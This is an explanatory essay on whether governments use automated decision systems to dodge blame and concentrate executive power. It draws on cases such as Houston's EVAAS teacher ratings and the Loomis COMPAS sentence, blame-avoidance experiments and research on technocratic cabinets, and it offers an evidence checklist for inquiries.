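# When AI is used to shift political blame and concentrate executive power, and how to tell

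## What automated decision systems are and what they are accused of

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Governments use these systems to fine drivers, pay benefits, choose which tax returns to check and help decide where prisoners serve their sentences. Employers, banks and insurers use them too. Critics accuse governments in particular of escaping blame for harmful or unpopular decisions through these systems while gaining more control over those decisions. A minister who did both would have more executive power (the power to carry out policy) and be less accountable for using it.

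Official definitions of automated decision systems are broad. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), counts any decision a public body makes with algorithms or artificial intelligence, whatever the degree of human input. The New Zealand Law Commission, in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), includes technology that only assists. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) distinguishes six forms, ranging from software that summarises information for an official choosing between options to software that decides and acts alone. Between these are systems that recommend a single outcome and systems that go ahead unless somebody stops them. An official's statement that "a human took the final decision" therefore doesn't rule out the use of an automated system. The paper cites a count of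 at least fifty-five systems used by the United Kingdom's government, many of them poorly understood.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind applies a fixed rule. Someone writes down a condition and a consequence, and a computer applies them to every case. Dutch speeding fines work this way. A camera photographs the number plate, the police pass the record on, and computers at a central collection agency issue the fine. Driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum, whatever the driver's reason. In principle, anyone with access to such a rule can read it, but in practice the rule can be hard to find. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax whose software programmers had added to for so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

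A risk score is a statistical estimate, usually based on past cases, of how likely something is. RentSense, a British product, analyses the payment patterns of social housing tenants to predict which of them are unlikely to pay their rent. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the landlord or agency acts. That choice cannot be settled by data alone, because it depends on how many false alarms the office will accept for each correct one, which is a matter of policy.

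A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to an instruction (the prompt). British ministers have piloted such models to analyse responses to public consultations and to draft answers to parliamentary questions. In a decision about people, an official might paste a grant application into a chatbot and ask whether it fits the government's new priorities. The policy would then consist of the prompt's wording, perhaps one sentence long, and whatever meaning the model's training gives to "priorities", because nobody has drafted a rule or set a threshold. The same prompt may produce a different answer tomorrow.

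Agencies often combine automatic and human decisions. According to Zouridis and his co-authors, computers decide about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that Dutch citizens file each year, and officials examine only the rest, which the software selects using fraud-risk rules.

### Who normally answers for a public decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which one party, the actor, has to explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the code of a benefits system provides transparency, which helps a forum do its work, but it does not meet this definition because nobody has had to explain or justify their conduct.

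In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power through a chain of officials, each accountable to the one before. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of seventeen West European countries edited by Kaare Strøm and colleagues, divides this delegation into four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from there to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. Complaints go back up the chain. A woman refused a benefit objects to her caseworker, who answers to a manager, and so on up to the minister. The minister answers to parliament, and its members answer to the voters. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen are outside this chain. Courts test whether the decision was lawful, while auditors and ombudsmen look into waste and bad administration.

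The chain of accountability was weak in places long before computers. British ministers must explain what their departments do and are expected to resign if something goes seriously wrong, but the Institute for Government's explainer *Ministerial accountability* points out that this rests on convention. A vote of no confidence in a single minister has no formal effect, and the prime minister decides who stays. Civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee represent their minister and cannot publicly give their own version of events. In 2020, after a furore over school-leaving grades in England that the exams regulator had calculated with an algorithm, the regulator's chief executive and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned under government pressure, while the education secretary stayed in office.

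Outsiders also struggle to tell who did what in a large organisation, because so many people contribute to a policy, often leaving before it takes effect. Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands. Confusion about who made a decision is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that software caused the confusion.

### Where the discretion goes

Discretion is an official's freedom to judge a case within the rules. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied what happened to this discretion in two Dutch agencies, one that fines drivers and one that pays student grants.

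The grants office began as what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called a street-level bureaucracy, in which the staff who deal with the public in effect make the policy. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They awarded girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

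The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers only pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail, staff typed in forms, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants entered their own data and employees built, maintained and connected the systems.

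The discretion passed to the people who turn a statute into software. They must decide what a vague term means, which definition to use and which databases to link. In one case, the administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. An error like this in the program applies to every student in the same position, while a caseworker who misreads the law gets it wrong only for her own clients.

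There are good arguments for automating these decisions. Software does not act on things an official happens to notice, such as a car outside the window. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions became much sounder legally where software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They limit their claim to large offices that process routine cases under detailed law, and leave open whether it holds for teaching, nursing or policing.

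In later work, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion, though it had become harder to see. In complicated areas of law, they note, officials can still influence the result through the information they enter. They also found that discretion had passed to people without senior positions. The Dutch fines agency housed a small group of software developers in a separate building and gave them no formal authority to decide anything, but adopted many of their ideas. Legally, a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application.

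The Dutch evidence shows discretion moving from many people to few, but it does not show discretion moving to the top of government. That would require someone at the top to tell the designers what to build, and whether this happened has to be established in each case.

### An invented example

Suppose a benefits office pays 100,000 claimants and gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100. Investigators review claims that score 80 or more and stop payment during the review, which takes six weeks on average. There are 2,000 such claims, and the investigators find an overpayment in one in five. Another 6,000 claims score between 70 and 79, and only one in twenty of these involves an overpayment. An official then lowers the threshold from 80 to 70.

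| | Threshold at 80 | Threshold at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims under investigation | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Real overpayments | 400 | 700 |
| Claims with nothing wrong | 1,600 | 7,300 |

Six thousand more people lose six weeks' money, and 5,700 of them have done nothing wrong. The extra cases include nineteen sound claims for every overpayment, compared with four before. The model has not changed and every claim has the same score as before, so an error in the model cannot explain the difference.

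One official did this alone by lowering the software's threshold. Without the software, and with a hundred caseworkers handling a thousand claims each, a manager would have had to tell all of them to find, on average, sixty more claims each to investigate. Some would have asked why or applied the instruction leniently, and one might have told a journalist. The official may still have been right to lower the threshold, since public money is at stake and 300 more overpayments were found. But somebody ought to be able to defend in public a change that added nineteen investigations that found no overpayment for each one that did.

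A claimant whose payment is stopped may struggle to find anyone who can explain the decision. The caseworker sees a flag on the file but does not know the threshold. The investigator can clear the claim but cannot explain why it was flagged. The firm that built the model correctly replies that its customer sets the threshold, but no letter names the official who set it. The minister answers to parliament for the whole department and may first hear of the threshold when a member asks about it. A court could review the decision to stop payment if the claimant knew enough to bring a case. The Public Law Project, a British charity, reports on its page *What we do* that people cannot scrutinise or challenge such decisions because the existing ways of finding out about them are inadequate. The Law Commission adds that judicial review, the procedure by which courts check whether official action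 is lawful, is not well suited to such decisions because public law developed to hold human officials to account.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, warns in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that automation risks producing many inaccurate decisions in a short period. The note requires express authority in legislation where the system itself makes an administrative decision. That requirement would arguably not apply to the invented office, because its software only selects the claims and a person stops the payments.

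### The blame question and the control question

The accusation against such an office raises two questions. The blame question is whether responsibility for the outcome moved away from the people who chose the rule, and the control question is whether power over the outcome moved towards fewer people, nearer the top. Bovens distinguishes control from accountability. Control means having power over someone, which can take the form of orders, budgets or laws, and holding someone to account is only one way of exercising it. Both questions are about change, so answering them requires knowing how the office worked before the software came. Comparing it with an ideal office instead would be unfair.

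Shifting blame and concentrating power can happen separately. Suppose the minister orders the lower threshold, announces it in parliament with the nineteen-to-one figure, and takes questions. Power has moved from a hundred caseworkers to one politician, but the blame falls on the person who made the decision. Now suppose head office, which used to set the threshold, leaves it to forty branch managers, who each tell claimants that the computer picked them out. The managers are dodging responsibility for a number they chose, but control has spread from head office to the branches.

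The answer to both questions is yes if the minister privately orders the change and then tells parliament that the system selected the claims. That is responsibility laundering, which means passing a decision through a system or body so that the people who made it seem not to have made it. The official who acted alone on that Monday is a harder case. Power over 6,000 claims did move to one person, but that person worked in a back office, and on the facts so far nobody has denied anything.

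The two parts of the accusation also need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the other. Letters to claimants and statements to parliament are evidence about blame, as is whether any named person has had to explain the threshold. For control, an investigator needs the record of who could change the system, who did, and on whose instructions.

The steps of an inquiry follow from this, and their order matters because the later ones depend on the earlier. The inquiry first distinguishes responsibility laundering from honest error and ordinary delegation, then examines what the accused stood to gain. Next it establishes who decided, whether the law allowed it, and who had given warning. It then separates the harm the model caused from the harm the policy would have caused anyway, and checks whether staff could overrule the system in practice. Only then can it judge whether power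 moved to the top of government. The last steps are to trace responsibility through the firms that supplied the software, test whether the public accepts the computer as an excuse, and write rules that keep a named person responsible.

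## Telling responsibility laundering from error and ordinary delegation

A claimant who cannot find anyone to explain a stopped payment cannot tell from that alone what went wrong. The minister may be using the software to avoid blame, but it is also possible that a programmer made a mistake, that the minister delegated the work for good reasons, or that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the most exact account of using software to avoid blame, which it calls agency laundering and which is the same wrong as responsibility laundering.

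### The five conditions

Rubel and his co-authors start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. Keeping the ship safe was the captain's job, and the drinking helped cause the wreck. If the captain also had the capacity to act responsibly, including access to the relevant facts, the captain is morally responsible for the wreck. For them, this means above all that other people may fairly demand the captain's reasons.

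On their definition, a person launders agency when all of the following hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. The person ensures that something else (a process, a machine, another person) helps to cause the outcomes in that area.
3. The person credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
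4. By doing so, the person obscures how far they caused the outcomes themselves.
5. As a result, the person fails to account adequately for events they are responsible for.

They illustrate this with a university department. The chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but dreads the anger of those who teach it. So she appoints a committee of people she knows want the subject gone, and afterwards tells the losers that the committee decided. In another version, the chair knows that any committee would vote the same way, but she appoints one because she believes in departmental democracy. In that case she isn't laundering responsibility. She only has to explain why she appointed the committee, and she can do so truthfully.

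The first four conditions plausibly hold in both stories, and much ordinary administration would meet them too. A tax office that trusts its software to add up is responsible for the sums, lets the software produce them and vouches for its accuracy. Laundering differs because the responsible party fails to account for the outcome.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district in Texas judged its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical product licensed from the software firm SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. Nine teachers and their union sued, and the facts here come from the court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017). In 2012 the district made weak value-added data a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It set a goal of retaining no more than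 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and its board's monitoring system defined an ineffective teacher as one with an EVAAS score of −2.00 or lower. The district also appraised principals on whether it met the goal.

Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions here. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, used EVAAS in those decisions, and vouched for the software's reliability. It defended EVAAS as a good measure of pupils' progress, but the dispute was about how much of that progress a teacher causes. Rubel and colleagues cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. A dismissed teacher therefore heard that she was ineffective, though her EVAAS score could not establish that.

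The court record supports much of this. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, and the district neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct them. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, reproduces the district's explanation that correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

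Still, the charge that the district obscured its own part is weaker than the rest. The district wrote down its goal and its cut-off. In each of three school years, 20% to 25% of the low-scoring teachers left, so a low score did not automatically lead to dismissal. The best evidence of laundering is the district's denial that it had dismissed anyone solely because of low scores. The judge found that the record indicated otherwise. The district had sent four teachers letters saying that its board had accepted the superintendent's recommendation to dismiss them, on grounds that included their value-added scores.

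The judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no fair way to check their scores, and the district settled that October. Education Week (2017) noted that the district itself could not see how SAS had calculated the scores. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

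Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores offenders from one to ten by comparing them with a similar group, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

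In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the justices held that the COMPAS score had not been decisive, because the judge had independent grounds. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering. The ruling requires judges to support any use of a score with their own reasons and forbids them to use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Chief Justice Roggensack added in a concurring opinion that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

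Their conclusion is right about the rule but less certain in Loomis's own case. The justices made the rule after Loomis was sentenced, so it cannot show how the judge reached his decision. The background report had warned that risk scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison, yet the judge listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. He did not say until a later hearing, when the sentence was being challenged, that he would have imposed it without them, and nobody can test that claim. Rubel and his co-authors admit that he may have been supplying reasons after the fact for a result COMPAS had suggested, in which case his explanation concealed the software's influence.

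The two cases differ because the judge in the COMPAS case gave reasons at sentencing that did not depend on the software, whereas the Houston district had written the EVAAS score into its definition of a bad teacher. Secrecy does not separate them, since trade secrets protected both programs.

### Other ways for responsibility to go missing

An official accused of laundering may reply that nobody was to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for, after Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. An operating manual normally passes control from maker to user, because the user can learn from it what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after its sale has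 no reliable manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses a business meeting, which the maker could not have predicted.

The argument applies to machines that change their own rules in use, so it does not cover the cut-off of −2.00 or a threshold that an official lowers. Even for the lift, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Rubel and colleagues go further, arguing that a firm that sells a learning toy without fully testing it launders its agency when it pleads that nobody could have foreseen the injury. Even where there is a real gap, developers and users should not stay silent. Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), compares them to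 the parents of a child who has broken something. Nobody blames the parents as if they had broken it themselves, but people expect them to apologise and put things right.

Bias laundering is narrower than agency laundering. Ceglowski's talk *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias* (2016) describes software that learns from an unfair past and reproduces its bias as seemingly neutral calculation. If police have over-patrolled a neighbourhood for years, a model trained on their records will direct patrols back there. In masking, a term Rubel and his co-authors take from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, somebody uses data mining to hide an intent to discriminate. A manager who does this may admit that she made the decision and lie only about why.

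In both of these cases, the computer takes the blame or provides the cover, but sometimes a person is blamed instead. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a worker who is blamed for a system they had little control over to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off the emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. A department can also launder responsibility this way by blaming the caseworker who clicked "approve", using the caseworker as the chair used her committee.

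The economist Dan Davies has a broader idea, the accountability sink. In the Salon interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as an arrangement that produces "a decision that nobody seems to have made". He planned a book on how terrible this was, then realised that no industrial society could run on personal decisions alone. A judge who follows the written law instead of a personal view is using a sink, and litigants are glad of it. Markets also serve as sinks. Governments blame the bond market for their own choices, and Uber's former chief executive said "The market is setting the price" about surge prices that the company's own software sets.

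Responsibility laundering is an act, often carried out through a structure called an accountability sink. Davies's book, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, says people are accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it. By this test, accountability for a threshold lies with whoever can change it, not with a caseworker who can't.

### Neutral-looking choices and the records they leave

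Critics of automated decisions also argue that software makes a contestable choice of values look like a technical fact. Ceglowski speaks of an "aura of logical inevitability". Houston's cut-off shows how this can happen. The EVAAS index divides a teacher's score by its standard error, which measures the score's uncertainty. Suppose one teacher's pupils fall 1 point short of average growth with a standard error of 0.5, and another's fall 4 points short with a standard error of 2.5. Their indexes are −2 and −1.6. If the board applied its cut-off to this index, as the software's rating bands suggest, it could call the first teacher ineffective but not the second, whose estimated shortfall is four times as large. There is a case for that, since the evidence against the first teacher is firmer. But it is still a choice about which teachers to put at risk, and people who see only the label "ineffective"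 would not know that anyone had made it.

Software's defenders can point to the same example, because anybody can redo that calculation and object to it. A principal who disliked a teacher would have left no formula to challenge, whereas the union could quote the district's 15% goal and its cut-off in court because officials had written them down as numbers. Caputo (2026) argues more broadly in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could help courts and legislatures question government records that are now too long for them to read. He would require agencies to keep a dossier on each model they use, recording its purpose, testing and versions, and to go through a fresh procedure when an update in effect amends a rule.

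Caputo is describing what agencies could do under new rules. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, agree that AI can make an organisation more transparent, but they point out that digital systems are not guaranteed to produce the necessary records or store them unaltered. Houston had records of its policy but none that would let a teacher check her score. So the buyer's choices largely determine whether software leaves better evidence than a human official would. Caputo also distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it.

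### Whether laundering needs a plan

Rubel and his co-authors leave open whether a person can launder agency by accident. Responsibility laundering means passing a decision through a system "so that" the people who made it seem not to have made it, and "so that" can mean either that they intended this or only that it happened.

There is a strong case that responsibility laundering doesn't require a plan. None of the five conditions includes one, and a teacher who can't get an explanation is just as badly off if nobody meant to withhold it. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* (2017) presents risk scores as a possible answer to judges' anxiety about sentencing, and a judge may want that relief without wanting to deceive anyone. Davies borrows the management theory maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which Nehrlich (2024) summarises as attending to a system's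 impact and not to anyone's intentions. Requiring a plan would also reward officials who deliberately avoid asking how their software works. Schmitz and Bryson argue that structures in which responsibility dissolves result from design decisions, and that an institutional design that permits them is negligent.

The case for including a person's state of mind in the definition starts with the word "laundering", which implies deceit. A shopkeeper who unknowingly banks a thief's cash has deceived nobody. The two department chairs are a stronger example, because both appoint a committee whose vote they can foresee and only their purposes differ. Rubel and his co-authors could reply that the first chair has more to explain, but that is only because of what she was trying to do. If the definition left out state of mind, it would be hard to tell sham delegation from honest delegation, and every organisation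 that follows written policies would face the charge.

Both arguments are good, and an inquiry can respect them by asking what the official knew when giving the explanation, without having to prove a scheme from the day of purchase. Suppose an official buys a benefits system in good faith, later reads a report on how many people with valid claims lose their payments, and then tells parliament that the computer selects the claims. That statement is deceptive even though the purchase was innocent. Houston's school district knew that scores could be wrong, because it had told teachers in writing why it would not recalculate them. An official who never knew, but should have found out, is negligent. Negligence is a serious finding, and inquiries can usually prove it more easily than deceit.

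### A checklist for the evidence

Dated documents matter most because the right finding can change during a single affair. An honest error becomes laundering once the person responsible learns of it and keeps blaming the system. What an official stood to gain may show where to look, but it does not prove any of these findings.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering | The person who chose the rule or threshold knew its effects and, when asked, attributed the result to the system or to junior staff | That person gave their own reasons on the record before anyone complained |
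| Honest error | The system departed from its written specification, and managers corrected it and told those affected once they knew | Staff reported the fault and managers kept the system running or refused to recalculate |
| Ordinary delegation | A public document names who handed over the decision and why, and that person answers for the choice and would have accepted a different result | The person chose the system for results already known, or altered it whenever the results were unwelcome |
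| Responsibility gap | The system changed its own rules in use, and reasonable testing would not have revealed the harm | A fixed rule or a threshold set by a person explains the outcome, or the supplier had warned of it |

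## Asking what politicians gain by handing decisions over

Officials who launder responsibility usually expect to gain from it, most likely by avoiding blame. In the sixteenth century, Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. A prince who does this gives up some control, because whoever takes over the decision may not decide as he would like. Critics of automated decision systems allege that these systems let a minister avoid blame while keeping control of the decision. To judge whether officials had a motive, an investigator therefore needs to know whether delegation shifts blame and how much control the official gives up.

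### Why politicians fear blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a government takes £10 a week from 100,000 people and gives it to another 100,000. On Weaver's account, the government loses support because the people who lose money react more strongly than those who gain it.

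Politicians who expect to be blamed keep painful choices off the agenda or look for a scapegoat. They may also leave the decision to someone else, or abandon their own position for the popular one. Weaver argues that politicians who mainly wanted good policy, or credit for it, would act differently.

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) cites research on local elections in which voters punished politicians for poor performance more than they rewarded them for good performance. Research on welfare reform, however, has found that governments gain about as much support when they raise benefits as they lose when they cut them. PoliSciData's *Taking the Fall Beats Shifting Blame*, a summary of survey experiments, reports that voters prefer leaders who accept responsibility for a crisis to leaders who deflect it. Avoiding blame may therefore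 be a mistake even for a purely selfish politician. But a minister who believes that voters remember losses will try to avoid blame whether or not it works.

### Where software fits among the ways of avoiding blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. One is the presentational strategy, in which officials try to change how people see the harm, as when a minister tells parliament that the system selected the claims.

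Agency strategies change who decides or who runs the service. A council might contract out its road repairs, hoping that residents will blame the contractor for potholes. Companies also use these strategies. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes the advertising of a firm that hires out temporary executives to businesses in trouble. The temporary executive would make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent managers could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

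Policy strategies work through the content of the decision. An official adopts a rule that leaves nothing to decide, and can then say that the rule required the result. Going strictly by the book is an old example. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) point out in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* that Hood lists "formulae, algorithms, computer programs" among these strategies, because an official with less discretion also has less responsibility for the outcome.

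That protection is honest only for the person whose discretion the rule removes. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office can truthfully say they had no choice, but the official who lowered the threshold cannot. An official who uses the caseworkers' excuse has moved from a policy strategy to a presentational one. Software can also serve as an agency strategy if a private firm builds it and the department treats the firm as responsible for the result. So finding a formula behind a decision doesn't show which strategy officials were using, if any. The investigator still has to ask whose discretion the formula limited.

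### Risk scores in a Wisconsin county

Hartmann and Wenzelburger looked for blame avoidance in criminal justice, where they most expected to find it. Judges can expect blame for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but usually not for locking up a harmless person. They chose Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, which had joined a federal programme of "evidence-based decision making" and signed a contract in 2009 for COMPAS, the program that later rated Eric Loomis. At the time of arrest, the county also uses a quicker tool, PROXY, which needs only a person's age, their age at first arrest and the number of earlier arrests. People it rates as medium or high risk may go on to COMPAS, which has 137 questions, if they agree to it after talking to a lawyer.

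Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed six people, including elected court officials, lawyers and county administrators, and found "no clear-cut evidence" of blame avoidance. The interviewees praised the risk scores for giving them information they had lacked. One compared sentencing without such tools to throwing darts at a board. Judges had begun to ask for the COMPAS assessment and to expect an explanation when it was missing. Prosecutors had become more willing to defer charges against first-time drug sellers whom the program rated as low risk. Hartmann and Wenzelburger conclude that officials mainly wanted to reduce uncertainty. The scores gave them a statistical estimate of a person's odds of reoffending, which they had not had before.

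This is fairly weak evidence against the charge. The researchers did not ask about blame directly, because the subject is sensitive, and they admit that the interviewees may have preferred not to mention it. The behaviour they describe also fits both explanations. A prosecutor who defers a charge because the score is low may have learned something about the defendant, or may have gained something to point to if the decision goes wrong. One interviewee said that an official with a score could say "with a clear conscience" that they had used the available information, but a conscientious official and one preparing a defence would both say this.

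When their own judgement disagrees with the score, officials who want information should sometimes decide against it, while those who want cover should rarely do so because, as Hartmann and Wenzelburger note, an official who decides against the score has more to answer for personally. A county's record of such decisions would be better evidence of motive than interviews.

### Does delegating to another person move blame?

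Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for real money. Player A could divide twenty points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. In some versions A could instead leave the choice to B, who had to make it. In another, A could leave it to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Afterwards one of the other two players could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the players held responsible.

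| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, in the version with the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A left the choice to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A more than two thirds of the punishment for an outcome that A could have prevented. A players seem to have foreseen this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. Delegating also earned the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame A more, and A players delegated in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

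A gave up some control in exchange for this. Of the B players who got the choice, 60% chose the fair split, which left A with five points instead of nine. An earlier experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, shows that players can reduce their blame without giving up control. One player could take $10 from a go-between, who then had nothing left to share with the intended recipient. Although this settled the outcome, an observer punished that player less than one who had kept the $10 directly. This is closer to the accusation against ministers, since the go-between had no real choice.

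The die resembles software in that nobody can take points from it. A still lost about a third fewer points for leaving the choice to the die than for choosing the unfair split directly. But the die is a poor model of a benefits system in other ways, because its odds were public and A could not adjust them, whereas an official who sets a threshold is more like a player who has loaded the die.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that gives each player a share in proportion to how much their move raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose observers initially think the unfair split has a 30% chance, and that a B player who gets the choice will be unfair 40% of the time. A raises the probability from 30% to 40% by delegating, and B raises it from 40% to 100% by choosing the unfair split. A has caused 10 of the 70 points and so carries one seventh of the responsibility,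 and B carries the rest. In general, if *p* is the initial probability and *b* is the probability that B will be unfair, A's share is (*b* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) and B's is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*). If delegating makes the unfair split less likely, B carries all the responsibility. This measure explained the differences in punishment better than measures based on how unequal the result was or on what the players intended.

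In the invented benefits office, a claim that scored 75 had no chance of a flag under the old threshold and was certain to get one under the new one. The software made no choice of its own, so by this measure the official who lowered the threshold accounts for the entire rise in probability. Bartling and Fischbacher also give chance no share of responsibility, but the students still let A off lightly for using the die. People may similarly be more lenient toward an official who used software than this measure justifies.

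### Smaller effects in public services

In the laboratory, everyone could see who had delegated what. James and his co-authors tested a situation closer to ordinary politics. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a town called Normaltown and showed them photographs of dangerously broken roads. Each person then saw one of four versions of the council's website and rated how far local politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

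People who read that politicians managed the repairs themselves gave an average blame score of 80.6. Blame was 4.2 points lower when a unit inside the council managed the repairs and 2.7 points lower when a private firm did, though the second difference could be due to chance. People who read nothing about who managed the work gave the lowest average, 75.4, so saying nothing reduced blame for these politicians at least as much as delegating did. The researchers also checked twenty real council websites. Sixteen described a service run by managers inside the council, and only one gave politicians an active part.

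Delegation removed about two thirds of A's punishment in Zurich but about a twentieth of the politicians' blame in Normaltown. The difference makes sense because the researchers told everyone that Normaltown's politicians funded the roads, and a council that hands over management but keeps the budget has not handed over much. James and colleagues use Hood's term "blame reversion" for blame that returns to the politicians who tried to pass it on, and suggest that some people blamed the politicians for choosing a private firm at all.

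The result for private firms has not held up everywhere. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea. They found that contracting out did reduce blame, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia. In a separate experiment, Piatak and co-authors found that people blamed whoever provided the service directly. On balance, politicians can expect some protection from delegating to other people, but how much depends on the country, the service and the delegate. A minister who bought software to escape blame would be relying on an effect that varies a good deal even when the delegates are human.

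### Cabinets of experts

The best-studied precedent for handing decisions to software is the technocratic cabinet, a government led or largely staffed by experts without party ties. Governments have been handing whole ministries to such outsiders for decades. Italy had a technocratic cabinet in 1995, under the former central banker Lamberto Dini.

Wratil and Pastorella (2017), in *Dodging the bullet*, asked why a party that could have the prime minister's job would let a non-party expert take it. They reasoned that parties would do this only when they risked losing many votes by governing and had little chance to carry out their own policies. In 469 government formations across 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013, political scandals and recessions made a technocratic prime minister more likely. The president's powers, the number of parties and the distance between them had no independent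 effect. Wratil and Pastorella conclude that parties choose technocrats to shift blame and to recover their credibility.

The statistics show when parties appoint technocrats, but the motive has to be inferred from the timing. Appointments during recessions are weak evidence that parties want to avoid blame, because a country in recession may simply want an economist in charge. Appointments after corruption scandals are better evidence, because a scandal gives parties a reason to keep their distance from government without creating a need for technical knowledge, although voters may want somebody with a clean record. An inquiry can look at the timing of an automated system in the same way. Automating a few weeks after a scandal about a department's own decisions looks more like blame avoidance than automating on a schedule set years earlier, though the scandal may have convinced the department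 that its staff were deciding badly.

*Going technocratic?* (Emanuele, Improta and colleagues, 2022) measures the share of ministries that went to people without a party in 655 cabinets across 20 West European countries from 1945 to 2021. The average share was 7.8%, and in the 2010s it was two to three times as high as in the previous three decades. The share rose with electoral volatility, the net percentage of the vote that shifts between parties from one election to the next. Each extra percentage point of volatility was associated with a share about 0.41 points higher, so a country where 20% of the vote shifts would have a share about eight points higher than one where none does.

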